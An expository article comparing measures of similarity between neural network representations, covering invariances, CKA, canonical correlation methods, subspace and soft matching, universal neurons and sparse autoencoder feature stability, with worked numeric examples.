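# Measuring similarity between neural network representations: CKA, gradient-based and manifold-based metrics compared

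## What would make two networks' representations the same?

Representational similarity measures are statistics that compare how neural networks encode the same inputs internally. A neural network is a stack of layers made up of neurons, and each neuron outputs a number, its activation, for every input. A layer's activations together form its representation of the input. Researchers compare representations to study how a network changes during training, how extra width or depth affects it, and how closely artificial networks resemble brains. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists more than thirty measures, which differ first of all in what counts as a difference between representations.

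Suppose we train two copies of one architecture on the same images, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights. Both copies reach about the same accuracy. Neuron 17 in one copy may respond to fur, but nothing in training pushes neuron 17 in the other to do the same. Training does tie each output neuron to a label, so if the third output means "dog" in one network, it means "dog" in the other. Hidden neurons have no such labels, so the simplest comparison, subtracting one network's hidden activations from the other's, mostly measures arbitrary differences in how the neurons are numbered. A better comparison requires first deciding which differences are arbitrary.

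### From activations to a matrix

Every measure starts by running both networks on the same fixed set of inputs, called probe inputs. One layer's activations form a representation matrix, with one row per probe input and one column per neuron. Suppose the probe inputs are photographs of a cat, a dog, a car and a truck, and the layer has only two neurons. The table gives the raw activations as pairs (neuron 1, neuron 2), followed by four altered versions of the layer.

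| Probe input | Raw | Centred | Swapped | Rotated | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (5, 3) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (0.4, 2.2) | (1, 2) |
| dog | (5, 1) | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, −2) |
| car | (1, 3) | (−2, 1) | (1, −2) | (−2, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| truck | (1, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) | (−0.4, −2.2) | (−1, −2) |

Neuron 1 is high for animals and low for vehicles. Neuron 2 is high for the smaller member of each pair.

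Centring subtracts each neuron's mean over the probe inputs. Neuron 1 averages 3 and neuron 2 averages 2, so the cat's (5, 3) becomes (2, 1). This changes the angles between inputs but not the distances. Klabunde and colleagues point out that centring relies on the assumption that adding a constant to a neuron's activations makes no difference worth measuring. This is usually easy to accept, since the next layer adds its own constants and can absorb the shift.

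The Gram matrix is a table of the inner products between the activation vectors for every pair of inputs. An inner product is the sum of the products of matching entries, so for the cat and the dog in the centred layer it is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. The cat's row contains 5 for itself, 3 for the dog, −3 for the car and −5 for the truck. The table describes how the layer arranges the four photographs, without reference to individual neurons.

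The span of a set of neurons is every activation pattern that a weighted sum of them can produce. Over the four photographs, the two centred neurons have the patterns (2, 2, −2, −2) and (1, −1, 1, −1). Their sum, (3, 1, −1, −3), is in the span. The pattern (1, −1, −1, 1), which is high only for the cat and the truck, is outside it.

Singular values measure how far the activations spread along a set of perpendicular directions, beginning with the direction of greatest spread. In the centred layer the two neurons vary independently, so the singular values are the lengths of the two columns, √(4+4+4+4) = 4 and √(1+1+1+1) = 2. In the rotated layer the columns have lengths of about 2.9 and 3.4, but the singular values are still 4 and 2 because they describe the cloud of points rather than the individual neurons.

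### Which changes leave a representation the same?

An invariance is a change to a representation that leaves a measure's score unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues say a measure should be invariant to exactly those changes under which one regards two representations as equivalent. A measure with too few invariances counts accidental differences, while one with too many misses real differences. The candidate sets of allowed changes can be ordered so that each includes all the changes in the previous set and more.

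The strictest standard here allows only permutation, which means renumbering the neurons. The swapped layer in the table is the centred layer with its columns exchanged. Subtracting the two entry by entry makes them look unrelated, because the squared differences add up to 40, exactly what two matrices of this size give when their inner product is zero. But renumbering the hidden neurons of any network, and moving their connections with them, leaves its function unchanged. Hardly anyone objects to ignoring permutation in hidden layers. It must count in output layers, since ignoring it there would make a network that labels every cat "dog" equivalent to one that labels it "cat". The objection is that allowing only permutation is too strict, because renumbering can't match two networks if one spreads over two neurons what the other keeps in one. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized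 Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, call one-to-one matching of neurons the most stringent notion of similarity.

The middle rung permits orthogonal transformations, which are rotations and reflections of activation space, together with uniform scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same positive number. In the rotated layer, for example, neither neuron separates animals from vehicles as cleanly as neuron 1 did, but the cat is exactly as far from the dog and from the car as before. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives a further reason to accept rotations. If the starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, as the usual random Gaussian weights do, then inserting a fixed rotation into a network's activations doesn't change the distribution of training histories, so the rotation a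 network ends up with is as arbitrary as the numbering of its neurons.

Someone who cares about individual neurons will not accept that a rotation leaves a representation the same. If one axis runs from "bright" to "dark", an example from Klabunde and colleagues, a rotation destroys what made the representation readable. There is also a mathematical objection, because between layers a network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. This is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), by Godfrey and colleagues, identifies the symmetries of this function, which are the linear remixes before the nonlinearity that some linear remix after it can reproduce exactly. For the ReLU, these are only permutations combined with a positive rescaling of each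 neuron. For example, doubling the weights coming into a neuron and halving the weights going out does not change the network's output. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that the symmetries of two other common nonlinearities, GELU and sigmoid, are also permutations combined with a rescaling of each neuron. Rotations are not among these symmetries. Applying the table's rotation to the raw activations changes the car's value on neuron 1 to −1.8, which a ReLU neuron cannot output.

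These exact symmetries do not fit neatly on the ladder, because they exclude rotations but include rescaling neurons by unequal amounts. Kornblith and colleagues show that a measure that ignores both rotations and unequal rescalings ignores every reversible linear remix, because any such remix breaks down into a rotation, a separate rescaling of each axis and another rotation.

The top rung is invertible linear transformation. The argument for ignoring such a transformation is that the next layer can compensate for it. A layer computes weighted sums of the activations it receives, so if those activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix A, multiplying the layer's weights by the inverse of A restores every sum. In the stretched layer, neuron 1 has half its centred value and neuron 2 has double. Suppose a neuron in the next layer gives weight 1 to each. It receives 2 + 1 = 3 for the cat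 in the centred layer. In the stretched layer, the cat's activations are (1, 2), and weights of 2 and 0.5 give 3 again. The same weights work for the other three photographs. Since later computations can stay the same, the argument goes, a similarity measure should ignore the change. Raghu and colleagues argued along these lines in 2017, and canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the pairs of directions in two representations that correlate most, has this invariance.

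Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should not be invariant to all invertible linear transformations. In the centred layer, the cat is at distance 2 from the dog and 4 from the car, and in the stretched layer these distances are swapped. A measure with this invariance must give both layers the same score, although the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog in one and the car in the other. Stretching also affects training. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step, makes its fastest progress along the directions of largest spread, at least in the linear case. So although the next layer could compensate for the stretch with suitable weights, training might not find them as easily.

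A second difficulty is that only the span of the neurons survives an arbitrary linear remix, and layers with enough independent neurons all have the same span. A neuron's centred activations over four photographs must add up to zero, so three independent neurons are enough to produce every centred pattern. If we add a third neuron with the pattern (1, −1, −1, 1) to the example, the layer has the same span as any other layer with three independent neurons, whatever that other layer computes. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that if two layers have at least as many neurons as there are probe inputs, and their activations are linearly independent across those inputs, every measure on the top rung gives them the same score. This can happen in practice, since some convolutional networks have more neurons in a layer than images in their training set. More probe inputs help when they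 are available, but they don't solve the problem of the cat and its neighbours.

### Aligning neurons or comparing tables

Having chosen a rung, one still needs a number, and there are two common ways to get it.

Alignment finds the permitted change that brings the two matrices closest together, then measures the remaining difference. If only reordering is permitted, this means finding the best pairing of neurons. If rotations and reflections are also permitted, it means finding the best one of those, and the remaining difference is the Procrustes distance. This difference is zero between the centred and the rotated layers. Between the centred and the stretched layers, each of the eight entries is off by 1, so the squared differences add up to 8, and no rotation or reflection reduces that total. This form of alignment needs matrices with equal numbers of columns. When one network is wider,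 the researcher pads the narrower matrix with columns of zeros or reduces the wider one to its main directions of spread.

Table comparison avoids the search by computing an input-by-input table for each network and comparing the tables, which are the same size however many neurons each network has. Swapping or rotating the neurons doesn't change the Gram matrix, which is a table of inner products. Stretching the layer does change it. The cat's inner product with the dog becomes −3 and with the car becomes 3, the reverse of the centred layer. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) reduces the comparison to one number, the cosine of the angle between two centred Gram matrices.

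An identity in Kornblith and colleagues connects the comparison of Gram matrices to the comparison of individual neurons. Multiplying the Gram matrices of the centred and stretched layers entry by entry and adding up the results gives 128. Taking the inner product of every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other, squaring each and adding them up gives 64 + 0 + 0 + 64, which is also 128. The equality holds for any two representations. Comparing Gram matrices therefore still reflects what the neurons have in common, because it adds up the relations between all pairs of neurons across the two layers, whereas alignment relies on one particular correspondence.

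Table comparison came into wide use through neuroscience. Researchers testing a computational model of vision against a brain have no natural way to pair the model's neurons with recordings from single cells or from voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed a way around this and gave the method its name. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the method in three steps. First, researchers choose a brain region or model layer and estimate its activity pattern for each stimulus. Second, they compute the dissimilarity between every pair of patterns, often as one minus their correlation, and collect the results in a matrix. Third, they compare the matrices of two systems, typically by correlating their entries, or the ranks of their entries if they can't assume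 a linear relation. The matrix entries already correspond because both systems receive the same stimuli.

The idea had been applied to artificial networks ten years earlier, in reply to a philosophical objection. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had argued that two activation spaces can be the same only if their dimensions mean the same things, which brings back the problem of deciding when two meanings are the same. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that two networks can be compared without knowing what their dimensions mean, even if they have different numbers of them. They took the Euclidean distance between every pair of inputs in each network (six distances for the four photographs) and correlated the two lists. Shifts, rotations and reflections don't change the distances, and uniform scaling doesn't change the correlation. This is a good answer to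 Fodor and Lepore if distances capture what matters about a representation. Someone on the top rung, who thinks stretching a representation changes nothing important, would have to reject that premise.

Comparing tables of distances between inputs still requires choosing an invariance, because the distance measure determines which transformations leave the table unchanged. Rotating a representation never changes its Euclidean distances, but it generally changes its correlation distances, which are computed after subtracting each input's average over the neurons.

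### What a score depends on

A similarity score always depends on the chosen invariance, the probe inputs and the layer. The effect of the inputs is easy to underestimate. If we remove the dog and the car from the example and compare the centred and stretched layers on only the cat and the truck, each layer consists of two points √20 apart. A rotation maps one pair onto the other, so the layers match perfectly on the middle rung. The layers themselves have not changed, but the comparison no longer includes the two photographs that distinguished them.

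After choosing a layer, one may also have to choose how to arrange its output as a matrix. A convolutional layer, the standard component of image networks, slides a set of small filters across each image and outputs a block of numbers with a height, a width and one channel per filter. If a layer outputs 8 by 8 positions with 512 channels for each of 1,000 images, treating each channel at each position as a separate neuron gives a matrix of 1,000 rows and 32,768 columns, while treating each position in each image as a separate row gives 64,000 rows and 512 columns.

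The wide matrix has far more columns than rows, so it has the counting problem on the top rung. On the middle rung, rotations of its 32,768 columns include every reshuffling of positions. As Williams and colleagues point out, a layer whose activations form a coherent spatial pattern therefore counts as equivalent to one in which a fixed shuffle has scrambled that pattern. The tall matrix lets only the channels mix and keeps each position in its place. But it requires both networks to have the same height and width at that layer, unless one enlarges the smaller map, and it treats a pattern shifted sideways by one position as different. Williams and colleagues also define a version that permits such shifts, but it requires a search over all of them. The tall matrix also has many more rows, though 64 rows from one photograph are hardly 64 separate inputs.

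## Do individual neurons, or small groups of them, match between networks?

If two networks differ only in how their hidden neurons are numbered, renumbering one should line its neurons up with the other's. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made the first systematic attempt to test this in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier, on photographs from the ImageNet dataset. The copies differed only in their starting weights, and their accuracies fell between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues then correlated every neuron in a layer of one network with every neuron in the same layer of another and looked for the best matches. In convolutional layers, they treated each channel as one neuron.

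In the first convolutional layer, 17% of neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. The cutoff is lenient, since a neuron with a correlation of 0.5 predicts only a quarter of its partner's variance. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear dependence, gave qualitatively the same results.

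A neuron without a partner may still carry information that the other network has. Li and colleagues imagined one network that uses six neurons to cover the variation among human faces and another that uses five. One-to-one pairing leaves the sixth neuron with an almost unrelated partner, even if both groups have the same span. They therefore predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. The predictions used an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that networks share small subspaces but not the particular neurons that span them. The evidence comes mainly from those two layers, because predictions for the third to fifth were poor even without the penalty, which Li and colleagues could not fully explain.

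### Matching groups by their span

In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) replaced these separate techniques with one definition. They describe a group of neurons by the span of their activation vectors, where a neuron's activation vector is its column of the representation matrix. They use the span because the next layer can compensate, which is the same reason behind the top rung of the ladder, applied to groups of neurons instead of whole layers.

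A group of neurons X from one network and a group Y from another form an ε-approximate match if every activation vector z in either group lies within ε|z| of the span of the other group, where |z| is the length of z and 0 ≤ ε < 1. The distance is the length of what remains after the best reconstruction of z as a weighted sum of the other group's vectors. With ε = 0.3, the remainder may be up to 30% of the vector's length, or 9% of its squared length. With ε = 0, the two spans must be identical, which Wang and colleagues call an exact match.

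Pooling two matches always gives another match. Each neuron was already within its tolerance of the opposite group's span, and adding neurons to that group can't shrink the span, so the distance can't grow. For each ε, pooling all the matches between two layers therefore gives a single match that contains every other, called the maximum match. Maximum match similarity is the share of all neurons in the two layers that belong to it.

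Checking every possible pair of groups would take far too long, but a simple pruning procedure finds the maximum match:

1. Start with all the neurons of both layers as candidates.
2. Delete every candidate in the first network whose distance from the span of the second network's candidates is more than ε|z|.
3. Delete every candidate in the second network that fails the same test against the first network's remaining candidates.
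4. Repeat until a full round deletes nothing.

The procedure never deletes a neuron in the maximum match, because the neurons that reconstruct it also remain candidates. When the procedure stops, every remaining neuron passes the test, so the remaining neurons form a match, which must be the maximum one. Every round except the last deletes at least one neuron, so the running time is polynomial. The paper's pseudocode compares the distance with ε instead of ε|z|. This agrees with the definition only when activation vectors have length 1, so the steps above use ε|z|, as in the definition.

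Suppose a layer of network A has three neurons with activation vectors u, v and w, and the same layer of network B has u+v, u−v and z. The vectors u, v, w and z all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and ε is 0.3. No single neuron in A matches a single neuron in B. For example, the best reconstruction of u from u+v alone leaves a remainder of 0.71. Pruning starts with A and keeps u and v, because u is half the sum of u+v and u−v, and v is half their difference. It removes w, which B's neurons can't help reconstruct. In B, it keeps u+v and u−v, which are combinations of u and v, and removes z. A second round removes nothing, so the maximum match pairs {u, v} with {u+v, u−v}. This match includes four of the six neurons, so the similarity is 4/6, or about 0.67.

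This match is also simple, meaning it cannot be built by pooling smaller matches. Wang and colleagues' decomposition theorem shows that every match is a union of simple matches, because a match that isn't simple is by definition a union of smaller ones, which can be split in the same way until only simple matches remain. The sizes of the simple matches show how fine the correspondence is. Many simple matches with one neuron on each side would mean that the networks correspond neuron by neuron, while having only large ones would mean that they correspond only at the level of groups.

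To find a small match around a chosen neuron, Wang and colleagues start from the maximum match, remove one other neuron at a time and prune again, keeping each removal if the chosen neuron remains. For exact matches between layers whose activation vectors are linearly independent, this gives a unique smallest match for each neuron, so there are at most as many simple matches as neurons. But the overlap of two approximate matches need not be a match, and the supplement to *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* gives examples with exponentially many simple matches.

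The decomposition isn't always unique either. Suppose networks A and B both have the neurons u+v and u−v, while A also has v and B also has u. We can match u+v in A with u+v in B and put the remaining neurons in a second group, or do the same starting with u−v. Both groupings are valid, so a list of simple matches may not be the only correct way to group the neurons.

### Near-zero scores in the middle layers

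Wang and colleagues tested two families of convolutional networks, VGG and ResNet, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For each experiment, they trained five networks from different seeds, compared the same layer in every pair and averaged the scores, which varied little between pairs. In convolutional layers, where each neuron produces many outputs per image, they repeatedly drew a random sample of outputs and averaged over the samples. The CIFAR-10 architectures listed in the supplement reached 91% to 95% accuracy.

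Similarity was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in the middle of deep networks. It was higher near the input and, in some networks, near the output. Wang and colleagues do not take either as evidence that the networks process images in the same way. Early layers receive the same images and have filters with few parameters, so their activations occupy a low-dimensional space, where matches are easier to find. Late layers must lead to nearly the same outputs when both networks are accurate. In VGG16 on ImageNet, the layers near the output showed no similarity, which Wang and colleagues attribute to that network's relatively low accuracy. This explanation is plausible but rests on few cases.

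Small simple matches were rare even where the overall score was higher. In one layer close to the input, with ε = 0.3, the maximum match contained 44 neurons of one network. In a layer close to the output, with a stricter ε of 0.152, the maximum match contained 118 neurons, and the simple matches that Wang and colleagues plotted ranged from about 85 to 110. The neurons in this later layer therefore matched almost entirely as one large group. The supplement shows a few small matches between fully connected layers, but Wang and colleagues conclude that almost no single neuron or small group learns a similar representation in both networks.

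They end the paper unsure whether networks trained from different seeds learn different representations or subspace matching is a poor measure of similarity. If the representations do differ, it's unclear what interpreting any one network tells us.

### Is subspace matching too strict?

The measure is suspect because each neuron counts either fully or not at all, so a tiny change in the activations can move the score from 1 to 0. In one example, a layer has two neurons in each network, with activation vectors s+a and s−a in the first and s+b and s−b in the second, where s, a and b are perpendicular. The networks share only s. If s has length 1 and a and b have length 0.31, each neuron's remainder is 29.6% of its length. With ε = 0.3, all four neurons match and the similarity is 1. If a and b have length 0.32 instead, the remainder is 30.5%, no neurons match and the similarity is 0.

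If a and b are as long as s, half of each layer's squared activation lies along a direction that both networks share, and adding the two neurons in either network recovers that direction exactly. The maximum match is still empty for any ε below 0.71. The paper's third reviewer raised this problem in a review published by NIPS (2018), asking about fully distributed codes, in which a weighted sum of all the neurons in one layer equals a weighted sum of all the neurons in the other but no smaller groups match. The reviewer thought it reasonable to say that the two sums compute the same thing, and pointed out that the method might miss this.

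The score also doesn't depend on how strongly neurons respond. If w and z in the earlier example had length 0.01 instead of 1, the matched neurons would hold more than 99.99% of the squared activation in each layer, but the similarity would still be 4/6. The tolerance is relative by design, so a faint neuron counts as much as a strong one. This makes sense if the next layer can amplify the faint neuron, but much less sense if most faint neurons carry noise.

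The measure does not belong on the top rung either, although its justification comes from there. In the example, replacing u and v with any other two vectors that span the same plane leaves the score at 4/6. But replacing v and w with (v+w)/√2 and (v−w)/√2, which only rotates network A's activations, lowers the score to 0. Both new neurons are partly made of w, which B lacks, so pruning deletes them. B's neurons cannot be reconstructed from u alone, so pruning deletes them too, and then u, which has no neurons left to reconstruct it. The measure allows any remixing within a matching group but can penalise remixing across the group's boundary, and there is no obvious reason why training would avoid such remixing.

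The third reviewer also asked how to interpret ε, how large a maximum match must be before two layers count as similar, and what score to expect by chance, such as between a trained and an untrained network. In the supplement's results on this last question, two untrained networks show some similarity, perhaps because their weights come from the same distribution, while a trained and an untrained network are much less similar. A positive score alone therefore doesn't show that two networks have learned the same thing. Another reviewer initially found the experiments too narrow, but all three recommended acceptance after the authors replied.

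These weaknesses don't refute the finding that small groups of neurons seldom match closely, but they do undermine the stronger claim that the middle layers have almost nothing in common. Kornblith and colleagues later found that CKA could reliably identify corresponding layers in networks trained from different seeds. Subspace matching can also overstate similarity when there are too few probe inputs, because it has the same counting problem as the top rung.

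### Do neurons line up better than chance?

*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) introduces a measure for testing whether the neurons of two networks line up better than arbitrary directions would, even when the networks differ in width. Each of the N neurons in one network holds 1/N of a unit of material, and each of the M neurons in the other must receive 1/M. A transport plan specifies how much material moves between each pair of neurons. The plan's total is the sum, over all pairs, of the amount moved times the squared distance between the two activation vectors. The soft matching distance is the square root of the smallest possible total. The best plan pairs the neurons one to one when the widths are equal, but some neurons must have several partners when they differ. The distance is a true metric, so it obeys the triangle inequality.

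This constraint removes a flaw in simply pairing each neuron with its most correlated partner, as Li and colleagues did in one of their analyses. Khosla and Williams give an example with two uncorrelated networks and a third, twice as wide, that contains copies of the neurons of both. Every neuron in the small networks has a perfect partner in the wide one, so both small networks score 1 against it, although they score 0 against each other. A wide enough network would look similar to almost anything by this method. The soft matching score, a correlation-based version of the measure, gives 0.5 for each small network against the wide one.

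For the layers {u, v, w} and {u+v, u−v, z}, with the vectors centred and scaled to length 1, the soft matching score is the average correlation under the best pairing. Two pairs correlate at 0.71 and the third at 0, so the score is 0.47. Rotating u and v to point along u+v and u−v raises it to 0.67. Maximum match similarity is 4/6 in both cases, which reflects that the two pairs of neurons span the same plane. The soft matching score also depends on whether the neurons lie along the same axes in that plane.

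Khosla and Williams used this sensitivity as a test. They chose a random rotation, applied it to one network's activations in steps and recomputed the score at each step. If the neurons' axes were arbitrary, rotating them further should make no systematic difference. Instead, the score fell gradually as the rotation increased, in both early and late convolutional layers. This held for ResNet20 networks trained from different seeds, for ResNet20 compared with VGG16, and for networks trained on CIFAR-10 compared with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes. The axes were similar but far from identical. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' near-zero scores, because a neuron can be closer to its counterpart than to a random direction and still fail to match it within a tight tolerance.

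Researchers call such non-arbitrary axes privileged. A likely cause is the nonlinearity between layers, whose symmetries do not include rotations. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* tests this idea by training networks on CIFAR-10 while pushing their axes towards or away from those of a reference network. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation in which hard tasks have so few minimal solutions that good performance alone can force networks to share axes at the level of single units. If so, the choice between strict and lenient measures would matter little for such tasks. That is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' ImageNet measurements, unless their networks were not minimal solutions or the task was not hard enough in the theory's sense.

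The choice of measure can also change conclusions about the brain. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, note that neuroscientists increasingly use methods that disregard the tuning of individual neurons. When Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with brain scans of people viewing 1,000 photographs, a linear prediction score ranked the models in much the same way for three visual pathways. Soft matching did distinguish the pathways, and the fit was best in the ventral stream, which neuroscientists associate with recognising objects. Khosla and Williams expected this of networks trained to classify objects, but that isn't independent proof that the stricter measure is right.

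### Universal neurons in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for shared neurons in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They took five versions trained from different seeds and recorded their neurons' activations over 100 million tokens (words and word fragments). For each neuron in one version, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the others. They then subtracted the highest correlation obtained after randomly rotating the other model's neurons within each layer, and called a neuron universal if the average difference exceeded 0.5. This subtraction provides the chance baseline that Wang and colleagues' reviewer had wanted, although Gurnee and colleagues admit there is no principled way to choose the threshold.

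In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another language model, but 4.16% in the small GPT-2. A neuron with a good counterpart in one seed usually had one in the others too. The universal neurons often have a clear meaning. Some respond to a particular letter, one to text that follows a comma, and one to medical writing. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights and to fire rarely but strongly.

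*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked these rare neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models and found that they appear early and grow in number, and that over 80% remain universal at later stages. Disabling them significantly worsened the models' predictions, and those in the first layer had the largest effects on the output. Part of this effect might come from their large weights, since disabling a neuron with large weights can do more damage whether or not other networks share it.

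### Sparse autoencoder features

Perhaps neurons are the wrong unit to compare. Many respond to several unrelated things, so two networks might share the same underlying features but divide them among neurons differently. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction in activation space. If these features are the model's real units, autoencoders trained from different random seeds should find the same ones, at least when trained on the same layer of the same model.

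They often don't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two autoencoders one to one. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner under two comparisons of its weights, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared for a layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% for a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so an interpretable feature won't necessarily appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose regard an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a list of the features that the model truly uses.

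Other experiments give very different percentages. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature of one reappeared on average in about 75% of the others. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features match between seeds in autoencoders trained on Gemma 3 and Llama models, under a rule that matches two features only if each is the other's nearest neighbour. The matching rule may not explain much of this gap, since Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly the same matches when they switched to strict one-to-one pairing. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap also falls with larger dictionaries and rises with longer training.

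Gerasimov and colleagues also found that about 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The unstable features contributed little to the reconstruction and often responded to surface details such as fragments of words, but the subspaces they spanned together did recur from seed to seed. To see how, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, whereas features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different runs can learn different axes for the same plane, as with {u, v} and {u+v, u−v}. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this may not account for every unstable feature in a real model. In a control experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features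 disappeared, which ties stability to what the model has learned.

All these experiments change the autoencoder's seed but keep the model fixed, so they measure noise from the autoencoder. Comparisons between models have to allow for that noise. If two autoencoders trained on one model share 30% of their features, finding 30% shared between two models is no evidence that the models differ. Much of the evidence from different models concerns broader dimensions of a representation. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examines more than 200,000 dimensions from varied image networks and finds some that recur across architectures and training tasks. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compares 162 models and finds that those with more widely shared dimensions better predict recordings from macaque visual cortex, with a correlation of 0.74. A dimension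 can draw on many neurons, so it can recur in networks that have hardly any matching neurons.

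## What does centered kernel alignment measure, and why did it replace canonical correlations?

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling published in 1936, identifies the dimensions that two networks share. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) used it to compare deep networks, and two years later Kornblith and colleagues argued for replacing it with CKA. Both measures compare the same patterns of activation but weight them differently.

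### Canonical correlations step by step

CCA starts from two centred representation matrices, X and Y. It gives every neuron a weight, so that each layer produces one weighted sum per probe input, and it chooses the weights that make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. The result is the first canonical correlation. It then looks for a second pair of sums with the highest remaining correlation, under the condition that each new sum is uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its own layer. This continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. If each layer's neurons are linearly independent, three steps give all the correlations at once:

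1. Replace the columns of X with perpendicular columns of length 1 that have the same span, and do the same for Y.
2. Take the inner product of every new column from X with every new column from Y, and put the results in a table.
3. Compute the singular values of this table, which are the canonical correlations.

The first step produces the invariance to invertible linear transformations. Any such transformation preserves the span, so the new columns can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which doesn't affect the singular values. But this step also discards information about how strongly the layer varies along each direction.

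For the photographs of the cat, dog, car and truck, let u = (½, ½, −½, −½), which is high for the animals, and v = (½, −½, ½, −½), which is high for the smaller member of each pair. These vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Apart from a factor of two, the centred layer from the first example is X = [2u, v] and the stretched layer is Y = [u, 2v]. Step 1 turns both into [u, v]. The table in step 2 then has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so both canonical correlations are 1, even though the stretch changed the cat's nearest neighbour.

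Researchers usually reduce several canonical correlations to one number by taking their mean or the mean of their squares, which Klabunde and colleagues list as the standard summaries. Suppose a third pattern, w = (½, −½, −½, ½), is high only for the cat and the truck. The layer [2u, w] shares u with X, and u accounts for 80% of X's variance, because variance is proportional to squared length and 2² is 4 out of a total of 5. The layer [2w, v] shares only v, which accounts for the other 20%. In both cases the canonical correlations with X are 1 and 0, so both summaries are 0.5, even though the first layer shares the main part of X's activity and the second shares only a minor part.

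### Two ways to discount weak directions

A layer with hundreds of neurons usually has many directions along which its activations barely change. If these are mostly noise, they will differ between networks and lower the mean canonical correlation. For example, if two 200-dimensional layers share 50 strong directions and the other 150 hold unrelated noise, the mean is only about 0.25, given plenty of probe inputs.

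Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), the method of Raghu and colleagues, removes each layer's weak directions before applying CCA. It uses singular values to select enough leading directions to explain 99% of the layer's variance, applies CCA to those directions and averages the correlations. In the example above, this would raise the score from 0.25 to nearly 1 if the noise were faint enough. Raghu and colleagues also found that networks need few directions to perform their task. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, they restricted a layer of 512 neurons to the 25 leading directions found by SVCCA, and accuracy stayed nearly the same. Matching that accuracy with randomly chosen neurons, or with the most active ones, required far more than 25 neurons.

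*SVCCA* defends the method in its appendix with a different example. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layers B and C have 200 each, of which 50 match A perfectly, but B's other 150 are noise and C's other 150 are useful. CCA gives the same correlations for A and B as for A and C. Removing weak directions shrinks B, but not C, to about 50 dimensions. The SVCCA score is still 1 in both cases because it divides by the size of the smaller layer, so the difference shows up only in the number of directions kept.

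A fixed cut-off also creates jumps in the score. With a cut-off at 75% of the variance, X = [2u, v] would keep only u and Y = [u, 2v] would keep only v, so their score would fall from 1 to 0. The formula in the appendix adds up the singular values rather than their squares. Under that formula, u accounts for only two thirds of X, so both layers keep both directions and the score stays at 1. A cut-off of 99% makes such extreme cases less likely, but the score still depends on which directions fall just inside it.

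In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) avoided the cut-off. They compared a layer at many points in training with its final state, and found that many canonical correlations were still changing after the network's performance had levelled off. They then selected the 100 directions that agreed best between an early point and the halfway point of training, and the 100 that agreed worst. The first group stayed stable for the rest of training, while the second quickly lost its correlation with the layer. Morcos and colleagues interpreted the first group as signal and the second as noise.

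Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every canonical correlation but gives more weight to those that account for more of the layer's activity. For each canonical direction in X, the weight is the sum of the absolute inner products between that direction and all of X's neurons, divided by the total for all directions. In X = [2u, v], the direction u gets 2/3 of the weight and v gets 1/3. The score is therefore 0.67 between X and [2u, w] and 0.33 between X and [2w, v], whereas plain CCA gave 0.5 for both.

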